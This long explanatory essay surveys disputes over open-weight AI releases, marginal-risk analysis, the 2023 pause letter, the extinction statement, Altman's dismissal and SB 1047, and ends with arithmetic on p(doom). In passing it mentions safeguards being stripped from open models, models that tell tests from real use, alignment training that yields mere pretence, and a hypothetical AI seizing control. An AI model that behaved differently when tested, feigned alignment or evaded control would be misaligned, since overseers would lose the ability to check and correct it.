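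OpenAI then released GPT-2 in steps. The first version, according to MIT Technology Review, had 8 per cent of the full model's size, and the next had roughly a quarter. A version about half the size followed in August, and in November 2019 OpenAI published the whole model with its findings:

- People gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.07 for the quarter-size one.
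- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.
- A program that OpenAI built to recognise GPT-2's text caught about 95 per cent of it, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Developers who had mocked the warning could cite the last finding, but GPT-2's harmless record is weak evidence about a stronger model, because GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI could say that caution had delayed the full release by only nine months, but the staged release can't have prevented much harm if the full model caused none that anybody noticed.

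Some open-source groups were cautious about releasing models in 2019. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model that spring, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar model, GROVER. Connor Leahy, a student with little experience in the field, spent about two weeks rebuilding GPT-2 himself. His version did worse than the original on many tests, and people at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, persuaded him that publishing it would set a bad precedent.

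OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 became a lasting grievance after the company built the far larger GPT-3 in 2020, kept its weights private and sold access to it. Withholding weights had begun as a temporary precaution but became part of the company's business.

### The alignment worriers who released models anyway

In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in public, and the group became EleutherAI. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and released a series of steadily larger models. GPT-NeoX-20B, released in early 2022, was for a time the largest open-source language model. It had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

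The group held its research discussions where anyone could read them, and adopted the open-source software principle that with "enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". It had also worked on alignment since its founding. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems might contribute to catastrophic or even existential risks, and that a public research group cannot screen every conversation for dangerous ideas.

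Members who feared misaligned AI had several reasons for releasing models all the same:

- Rich companies already had the technology. EleutherAI listed Megatron-LM, HyperCLOVA, Wudao 2.0 and several others. It expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors to cause more than 99 per cent of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep such models from them.
- The dangerous knowledge was that large language models were possible and improved predictably with size, and everyone in the field already knew it.
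- The first AI powerful enough to transform the world might well resemble existing language models, so alignment researchers outside the companies needed such models to study.
- EleutherAI's models were far behind the best ones, so releasing them added little to the race.

The third reason is the strongest, and it holds whatever the companies do. The others are weaker, because a release can move people into the dangerous 1 per cent, such as a small group that wants to do harm but couldn't have trained a model. The last reason would also no longer hold if open models caught up.

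EleutherAI also feared concentrated power and wanted to make sure that the study of large models was "not restricted to a handful of companies". Stella Biderman, a leading member, told the US Senate in a written statement that withholding GPT-3 had stifled research into what such models could do and where they failed or showed bias. Leahy eventually gave more weight to the risk of catastrophe from AI. In 2022 he started Conjecture, an alignment company that does not publish its models by default, while EleutherAI continued to work openly.

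### Two releases that nobody could take back

Stability AI, a start-up that had also supported EleutherAI, released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It was one of the first text-to-image programs to become widely available outside research. Users quickly bypassed its filter against sexual images, and pornography made with its offshoots spread across the internet, including pictures of real people who had not consented. This case fits the community's hopes badly, because wide access gave new power to the people who made the pictures but not to the people shown in them.

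The second release was partly an accident. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. By March somebody had put the weights online for anyone to copy, and hobbyists soon had versions running on ordinary laptops. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to object to how the company had released the models.

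The senators thought Meta had lost control of a powerful tool, but many developers saw thousands of people learning to run and improve language models that only large companies had been able to use, with no disaster following. Meta seems to have agreed with the developers, since it published Llama 2 in July under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it.

### The argument for openness

In October 2023, as governments prepared to meet at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the open-source community's best-known reply. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* conceded that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation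 could concentrate power.

The more than 1,800 signatories included Biderman, Andrew Ng, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. AI ethics researchers such as Joy Buolamwini signed, as did Anjney Midha of a16z, whom they would have opposed on many other issues. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* acknowledged that the signatories held different views of open-source AI. The list shows what prominent supporters could agree on, but it is much weaker evidence of what the typical person who uploads a model to Hugging Face thinks.

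One of the developers' three arguments is that scrutiny finds faults. This holds for software because a programmer can read the code, see the mistake and send everyone a correction. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, and finding a fault does not repair the copies already in use. But researchers learn a great deal from open models. For example, they have used them to discover attacks that also work on closed systems. This helps the companies that run those systems fix the weaknesses, though it may help attackers first.

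Another argument is that wide access spreads power. A company with a closed model decides alone what the model will refuse to discuss, while anyone can adapt an open one. But access to weights does less to spread the power to build models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimate that renting the computers to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million (3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour). They also doubt that open models will loosen the hold of the few companies that make the chips. Much of the community was working with models that one very large company had chosen to give away and could stop giving away.

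The last reason is that outsiders cannot check a closed laboratory's work. Companies retire old models, so other scientists can't repeat experiments on them, and safety filters hinder some research. Publishing the weights only partly solves this, because the weights don't reveal the training data, which researchers need to trace a model's biases or find out whether it was trained on the test questions.

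Critics of open release argue that nobody can recall a published model and that users can remove its safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) weighs such risks against the benefits and considers other ways to obtain those benefits, such as giving selected researchers access. Open-source developers tend to dislike that compromise because someone has to decide who gets access.

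### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, who included Biderman and other advocates of openness, thought the two sides were talking past each other because they never agreed what to compare an open model with. They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm without it

The second term is not zero, because criminals already have search engines, older software and closed models. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to take six steps:

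1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Describe the harm such people already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compare open language models with web search when they discuss biological weapons. An open model can give accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet. The useful experiment therefore compares how well two groups do the same written task, one with the internet and the other with the internet plus a language model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies of this kind, and neither found that the models helped significantly.

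OpenAI ran one of the two studies, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts who had GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts with the internet alone, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is better evidence against a large one. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle for such attackers.

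They also worked through two other threats in full, with opposite results:

| | Searching software for security flaws | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Before open models | Attackers and defenders both had automated tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| What open models added | No known case of successful malicious use | Non-experts could make convincing images of a chosen person |
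| Defence | Defenders can run the same tools and fix the flaws first | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found that six had left out part of the analysis. The omissions don't make those six studies wrong, but the studies alone can't show that open models made the danger worse.

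The test improved the debate, and advocates of openness adopted it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Mozilla and Columbia University meeting, summarises its six steps. But the test leaves out the danger that rationalists care about most. Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote, and say that their framework cannot handle threats nobody has thought of yet. The test also doesn't weigh the harm of a release against its benefits.

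The baseline also shifts with each new model. If each of ten successive models raises the harm a criminal can do by 5 per cent over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the tenth model lets the criminal do 63 per cent more harm than before the first. Researchers can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed point, such as what people could do before any of the ten existed.

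### Is extinction talk a device of large companies?

Many open-source developers also suspected that the companies warning about extinction wanted to get rid of competitors. In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, so they were creating fear of human extinction. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Andreessen had made the same point when he compared such companies to bootleggers, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later repeated versions of it. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests.

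The companies certainly had a motive to support rules that would hold back open models. In May 2023, a Google engineer warned in a leaked memo that open-source developers were quickly eroding the company's lead. The same month, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Large companies can spread the cost of complying with such rules over millions of customers, unlike volunteer projects. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some proposals would have made developers responsible for what happens to a model after release, which the makers of open models can't monitor. Such rules would favour closed companies even if nobody intended that.

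Altman's language has also shifted with his interests. His blog posts of 2015 were alarmed, but his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction and names changes in the job market as the only specific downside. By then OpenAI no longer needed fear to attract money or staff. The shift is equally consistent with cynicism, with sincere belief under pressure from investors, and with a change of opinion as the models turned out to be manageable.

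The strongest evidence against the charge is about timing. Altman's 2015 warning came before he had a laboratory to protect, and Sutskever's email of January 2016 gives safety as the reason for secrecy, in private, years before OpenAI had a product. (It does not show that safety remained the reason once there was one.)

Leaders of the largest technology companies also mostly played down the danger. Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos called it overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. These statements contradict the claim that the whole industry invented the fear, but not the narrower accusation against the few laboratories that did warn of extinction.

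Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill with binding rules for the biggest models. A company hoping for favourable rules would also fight unfavourable ones, so their opposition does not prove that they never wanted regulation, though people often cite it as proof. OpenAI's own proposals in 2023 would have let companies and open-source projects build models below a high threshold without a licence. This makes it less likely that OpenAI meant to shut out hobbyists, though the threshold would have limited what they could build without a licence.

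Many of the people who were most worried had nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. AI Impacts had also found some concern among researchers as early as 2016. A warning can still be true if a company benefits from it, and critics of these warnings had interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which gained when free models undercut its rivals, and a16z was about to invest in Mistral, whose chief executive signed the Mozilla statement.

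The charge is most convincing when it is about particular rules. A licensing scheme deserves suspicion because it can entrench the leading companies even if everyone who proposed it was sincere. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, made a version of this argument without accusing anyone of bad faith. They urged the White House and Congress to be very careful about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

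### Open-weight models in 2026

Governments have since become friendlier to openness. Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* contrasts the Bletchley Park summit, where Mozilla thought officials treated open-source AI as a risk, with the February 2025 Paris summit, where it saw growing agreement that openness helps safety.

Open models have also come much closer to closed ones in performance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported scores close to those of o1, which OpenAI had first shown only four months earlier.

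With a gap that small, open models are no longer far from the frontier, which removes one of EleutherAI's original reasons. It also makes the marginal-risk test harder to pass by default. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring for any open model that overtakes the closed ones. It also reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, and that testing before release has become harder because advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It uses R1 to show that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical when users can still bypass a model's safeguards. The low rating for software flaws in 2024 depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers, which is less certain when attackers can download a model close to the best.

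People who fear concentrated power have seen some progress. Anyone with enough hardware can now run a much stronger model than GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI withheld in 2020. But only a few large companies still train such models, and they can still decide not to release the next one.

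## How did the disputes of 2023 and 2024 sort people into camps?

Between March 2023 and September 2024, people who had argued about AI on their own forums for years had to take sides in public. Four successive disputes concerned an open letter asking for a pause, a one-sentence warning about extinction, the leadership of OpenAI, and a Californian safety bill. Reporters increasingly described them as one fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted more of it, but the lists of signatories fit that description badly.

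### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. During the pause, experts would write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The institute's reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such things, so people could sign out of fear of the machines or distrust of the companies.

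Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that the institute had not explained how to measure a model's power or how anyone would verify a pause. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy, who had co-founded EleutherAI. At first the institute listed names without checking them, so "Xi Jinping" appeared, as did Yann LeCun, who had not signed. The institute later listed 31,810 signatures.

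For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of the first signatories to ask what they had meant, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had expected a pause, and most did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Some signed to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others to alert regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power. With only 37 replies, these proportions may not hold for all the early signatories, let alone the thousands who signed later, but a signature was clearly weak evidence that someone feared extinction.

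Many rationalists who did fear extinction would not sign the letter. Yudkowsky declined because he thought six months was far too short, and wrote in *Time* that governments should halt large training runs everywhere and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His colleague Nate Soares also thought the letter too weak, but signed it as a step in the right direction. In *On the FLI Open Letter*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the pause mainly as practice for cooperating. He thought it would change little, since at most four organisations could train anything beyond GPT-4 within six months, but companies that had cooperated once might manage it again when it mattered. He regretted that the institute had mixed job losses with extinction, which he thought needed very different responses.

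Others in or near the rationalist community opposed the letter outright. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, thought that language models would not lead to AGI and were distracting people from work that might. Robin Hanson saw little risk from AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, feared that asking for a pause so early would make people ignore a later alarm. The forecasting researchers Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil also objected.

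Most comments on *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, LessWrong's discussion of the letter, were critical. One commenter argued that the pause would bind only OpenAI, since no other laboratory was close to training a larger model, and would let less careful rivals catch up. This assumes that OpenAI's lead was worth protecting and would have lasted without a pause, but Google and Anthropic had models roughly as good as GPT-4 within about a year. Another commenter thought that a limit on model size would push researchers to get more from smaller models, which would be harder to control later. Later developments support this objection more, because companies did learn to get far more from the same amount of computing power, though they would probably have done so without a pause.

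### Five kinds of pause

Effective altruists took up the question in September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on the EA Forum. The participants agreed that AI was dangerous, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* they couldn't agree on what a pause was. Scott Alexander sorted the possible positions into five:

- A simple pause would last six months or so, starting at once.
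- A surgical pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and last only as long as the careful laboratories' lead over their rivals.
- A regulatory pause would last until governments had built an agency able to inspect the strongest models.
- A total stop would continue for decades if governments could enforce it.
- The last position was to have no pause.

The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the first position, although several participants had signed the letter that asked for it. Alexander concluded that people had signed it to show support for one of the other positions.

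The main technical objection was that a pause would create a "compute overhang". Chips would keep improving, so laboratories could make one large jump when the pause ended, instead of several small steps that would let them find and fix mistakes. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it would grow by about 15 per cent during a six-month pause and 16-fold during a ten-year one. The objection is therefore weak against the institute's proposal but strong against a long halt, unless governments lift the restrictions gradually.

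Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models at EleutherAI, made the strongest case against any pause. She argued that alignment was going fairly well, that researchers needed advanced models to study, and that a pause would drive work to countries and illegal laboratories that cared less about safety. Several people replied that training a model to behave well might produce one that only pretended to share human aims.

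Quintin Pope worried more about AI giving dictators and corporations too much power, and favoured rules that helped small laboratories catch up. David Manheim wanted a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, while Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute defended a total stop. Holly Elmore, who thought campaigners should appeal directly to the public, led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought a world that never built it was even more likely to suffer disaster or decline within a century. He favoured short, carefully designed pauses.

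### Outside the safety community

Open-source developers disagreed about the letter too. LAION, a German non-profit that assembles public training data, published a counter-petition a week after the letter's date. In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) called a slowdown "understandable but untenable", because companies and states would carry on in secret while public researchers fell behind. They asked governments to build an open research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, with at least 100,000 advanced processors.

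LAION's petition *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) called for democratically elected institutions to oversee a public AI research centre, and for safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for dangerous germs, for high-risk work. It proposed regulating a public facility rather than licensing private firms. The petition has 3,627 signatures on openPetition, about one for every nine on the pause letter. Hahn's *Open-source AI* used LAION as the example of open-source opposition, but Mostaque, who had trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, signed the pause letter.

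Cryptocurrency executives also split. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the payments company Ripple, signed the letter calling for a pause. Brian Armstrong, who runs the exchange Coinbase, called a pause "a bad idea", arguing that there were no real experts to settle the matter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coinbase CEO Thinks Halting AI Development Is a Bad Idea* (2023). That September, he said governments should leave AI alone, as they had mostly left the internet, and developers should decentralise it and publish the code, according to ForkLog's *Coinbase CEO opposes AI regulation, calls for industry decentralisation*. He also gave national security as a reason for speed.

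The founders of e/acc found it disheartening to see technologists so timid about their own work, The New Atlantis reported. Andrew Ng called a moratorium "a terrible idea". He said governments would have to enforce it, which he thought would set an anti-competitive precedent. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, also worried about a loss of competition, though he was a critic of the industry. He expected the letter to benefit the companies it was meant to restrain, because it exaggerated what their products could do.

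The linguist Emily Bender objected even though the institute's first footnote cited a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She argued that the dangers came from the concentration of power in people's hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments, and had never come from AI being too powerful.

The American public was much more supportive. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development; 69 per cent supported it and 13 per cent opposed it. YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no opposing view. That probably raised support, but it can hardly account for a majority of five to one.

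No laboratory announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also said the letter lacked technical detail.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang had founded the year before, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of professors.

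The pause letter had named culprits and proposed a remedy. The new statement gave only a problem and a judgement of its importance, which makes it an unfinished frame in Entman's terms. People who disagreed about everything else could therefore sign it, including the heads of companies that were racing one another. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* had signed the pause letter and thought it had helped the debate, but preferred the new statement in some respects because they expected a simple claim to attract a broader coalition and keep the discussion on topic.

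The signatories had a large disagreement about what to do. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, described two camps. One wanted its own company or country to reach superintelligence first and do it safely, and the other wanted nobody to race. Both could sign the same one-sentence statement in 2023 because it did not address whether to race.

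Sceptics disputed how high AI ranked among global risks as much as they disputed the risk itself. LeCun said that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet. Ng agreed that pandemics and climate change threatened large parts of humanity, but he saw AI as part of the solution and concluded that its development should speed up. Narayanan thought the warning drew attention away from present harms.

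Many open-source developers found the company heads' names the most suspicious part of the statement. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two weeks earlier, which fed the charge that large companies wanted rules to shut out rivals. Accelerationists shared that suspicion, and Andreessen's first essay on AI appeared a week after the statement.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board could do this because OpenAI was still legally a non-profit that controlled a business, and its directors had a duty to its mission, not to investors. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his seat as chairman and resigned.

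Four directors had made the decision. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. The directors gave almost no explanation, so the public attributed the decision to Toner's and McCauley's connections to effective altruism.

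Over the weekend the board appointed a new chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch who had recently said that AI development should slow to a small fraction of its speed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him, including Sutskever, who now regretted his part. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who would stay.

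Accelerationists celebrated Altman's return as a victory over effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism for endangering the benefits of AI. Altman was an odd hero for this side because he had signed the extinction statement six months earlier, though he had once joked to Beff Jezos on Twitter that nobody could out-accelerate him.

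Effective altruists were divided and embarrassed. Many defended the directors' right to act but could not defend their silence. Jaan Tallinn, a large donor to the movement, told the news site Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile this kind of voluntary governance was, and that the world should not rely on it. Zvi followed the affair closely and concluded that it was mainly a struggle for control of the board. Altman had tried to remove Toner after she co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

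The evidence supports Zvi's reading better than the view that the dispute set safety against speed. When Shear took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. That finding is not neutral, because the investigators worked for a board that had kept Altman. But Toner's account also centres on trust. She said in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In her account, safety mattered because the directors couldn't supervise it without being able to believe what Altman told them.

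The employees' letter is weak evidence of what they thought about AI risk, because many of them held shares that they expected to sell soon at a valuation of about $86 billion. The sale depended on the company surviving.

### The Californian bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harms, including mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, so opponents could easily present it as the extinction statement turned into law.

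Open-source developers objected to several provisions, and Wiener changed most of them in stages.

| Provision | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or performing about as well | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million |
| Shutdown | Developers of models not shown to be safe must be able to stop every copy | Developers must be able to stop the copies they control |
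| Modified copies | The original developer stays responsible | Responsibility passes to anyone who spends more than $10 million on a large modification |
| Assurance | Developers certify safety, on pain of perjury | Developers publish a safety plan and take "reasonable care" |
| Enforcement | A new state agency, and lawsuits before any harm | No such agency, and penalties mainly after harm or an imminent threat |

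The original shutdown rule would have made it nearly impossible to publish the weights of a covered model, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The amendment removed that problem. The cost threshold protected hobbyists, since it was about 17 times the cost of renting the computers to train Llama 2. Even Llama 3.1, the largest open-weight model Meta had released by the summer of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than two fifths of the compute limit.

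A company that published a covered model's weights could still be liable if somebody cheaply modified a copy and caused a catastrophe, unless the company had taken reasonable care to prevent it. Researchers had already removed Llama 2's safety training cheaply, so a developer could hardly claim it had thought such changes unlikely. Supporters of the bill replied that a careless developer could already be sued for negligence under existing law. If so, the bill added less than its opponents feared, though it would have allowed suits by the state's attorney general as well as by victims.

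Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote jointly to Wiener in August to object to the bill. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, argued that lawmakers should regulate deployed systems, not the release of models. Google, Meta, OpenAI, a16z and Y Combinator also opposed the bill, and Y Combinator organised a protest letter from more than 140 start-ups. Anthropic criticised the first versions, won many of the August amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

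Most rationalists and effective altruists who spoke up supported the bill, though some complained that it was weak. They also had some unexpected allies. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who founded Creative Commons and spent much of his career defending open culture, signed a letter supporting it with Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk called it a tough decision but supported the bill, a few months after his company published the weights of a model. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed it, several of them against their employers' position.

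Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. Wiener had raised the threshold to spare small developers, but Newsom considered the focus on large models a defect. A law that addressed his objections could have covered many more open-source projects than SB 1047.

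### Who stood where

The table leaves out many individual exceptions. A dash means that the known reactions are too few or too scattered to summarise.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Altman's removal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalists | Divided | — | Critical of Altman, but puzzled by the board | Mostly for |
| Effective altruists | Divided over what kind of pause | Favourable, on thin evidence | Divided | Mostly for |
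| Open-source developers | LAION against, Mostaque for | Suspicious of the companies that signed | — | Mostly against |
| Cryptocurrency communities | Armstrong against, Larsen for | — | — | a16z against; users unknown |
| Wider technology world | Divided | Laboratory heads for; LeCun and Ng against | OpenAI's staff and investors for Altman | Companies mostly against; some employees for |
| Accelerationists | Against | Against | For Altman | Against |

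Only the accelerationists, who define themselves by opposing a slowdown, gave the same answer on every proposal. Opinion in the other communities depended on the proposal.

### "Doomers", "decels" and the two-sided story

"Doomer" was an insult before the AI disputes. People had used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation, and from about 2018 it was the name of a gloomy young man in a popular internet meme. The word was easy to apply to rationalists because they had long asked one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky had written about dying with dignity. After ChatGPT's release, critics used it for anyone who mentioned extinction, whether that person put the chance at 2 per cent or 98. Zvi preferred "notkilleveryoneism", a clumsy word that described an aim.

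"Decel", short for decelerationist, came from e/acc and originally covered much more than AI. The New Atlantis describes decels as people who are passive and overly cautious about the future, and suggests that employees of large technology companies were the best example. On Twitter it also helped that the word sounded like "incel", a term for resentful men without girlfriends. Because "decel" described a temperament, people could use it to dismiss a proposal without discussing what it would slow down or for how long. The label could apply to both Yudkowsky's worldwide halt and Manheim's inspection agency.

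The press twice reduced the arguments to two sides, and chose different sides each time. After the pause letter, it usually described a dispute between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, leaving out accelerationists. Bristow and colleagues call this division a caricature, and point out that both groups distrusted companies' promises and supported many of the same rules. After Altman's dismissal, the press described a dispute between doomers and accelerationists, leaving out ethics researchers. The Economist, for example, wrote of "doomers" and "boomers". LAION, which wanted faster research under public control, didn't fit either account.

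The disputes sorted people into camps partly because they allowed few answers. A petition lists only its supporters, a chief executive either returns or doesn't, and a governor can only sign or veto a bill that reaches his desk. Vardi, who rejected nearly every line of the pause letter, and Soares, who thought it too mild, each counted as one supporter.

Bristow and colleagues worry that "ideological sorting" will follow, a political science term for people's views coming to line up with their membership of one group or the other. When sorting is low, each side contains "surprising validators", members such as Lessig and Belrose who hold an unexpected opinion and can explain the other side to their own. Nobody surveyed the communities in the same way before and after these disputes, so it isn't known whether such people became rarer.

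Rationalist opinion may have shifted towards a pause. After the 2025 LessWrong poll *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, its organiser concluded that rationalists seemed to prefer a global pause now or soon, though people who answer such a poll may feel more strongly than those who don't. The EA Forum's version, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, offered 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to the strictest limits. SB 1047 was the ninth position, two steps beyond no regulation and no subsidy, and just before the first pause.

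## Do the communities disagree about facts, forecasts or values?

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could read the same bill, and hardly any of them wanted a catastrophe. They could still disagree about what was likely to happen, what would cause it, what the key words meant and which harms mattered most. People can look up a disputed fact, wait to see whether a forecast comes true, and sometimes run an experiment to test whether one thing causes another, but evidence alone can't settle how much freedom to give up for safety.

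### How small differences multiply

Two people can share the same values and still be far apart on AI risk. In an invented example, Ada and Ben both think that permanently losing control of AI would be a disaster. They agree that this would take four steps, and each of them gives every step a probability.

| Step | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI that outdoes them at most intellectual work | 0.8 | 0.5 |
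| Some such system pursues far-reaching goals that conflict with theirs | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| People fail to notice or correct it in time | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It takes control from humanity permanently | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All four (multiplied) | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Ada's p(doom) is 120 times Ben's, although their estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of five. If they compared only their overall estimates, Ada might think Ben callous and Ben might think Ada hysterical.

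Critics of such sums object that the steps are not independent. Multiplying is still correct if each estimate takes the earlier steps for granted:

p(doom) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

Here P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. People often judge each step on its own, which can badly distort the total. Suppose Ben thinks there is a one-in-20 chance that alignment is so hard that the last three steps are bound to follow the first. His estimates for those steps, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, are averages over that case and all the easier ones. Multiplying all four of his estimates gives 0.1 per cent, but the right answer is about 2.5 per cent, because in the hard case the last three steps always follow the first. Dependence can also lower the total, for example if an early failure frightens people into being careful.

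A chain of steps also describes only one route to disaster. Nate Soares thinks it is more natural to ask what would have to go right. If survival requires four successes, each with an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of disaster is 59 per cent. People therefore tend to reach a higher estimate of disaster when they list what must go right than when they list what must go wrong.

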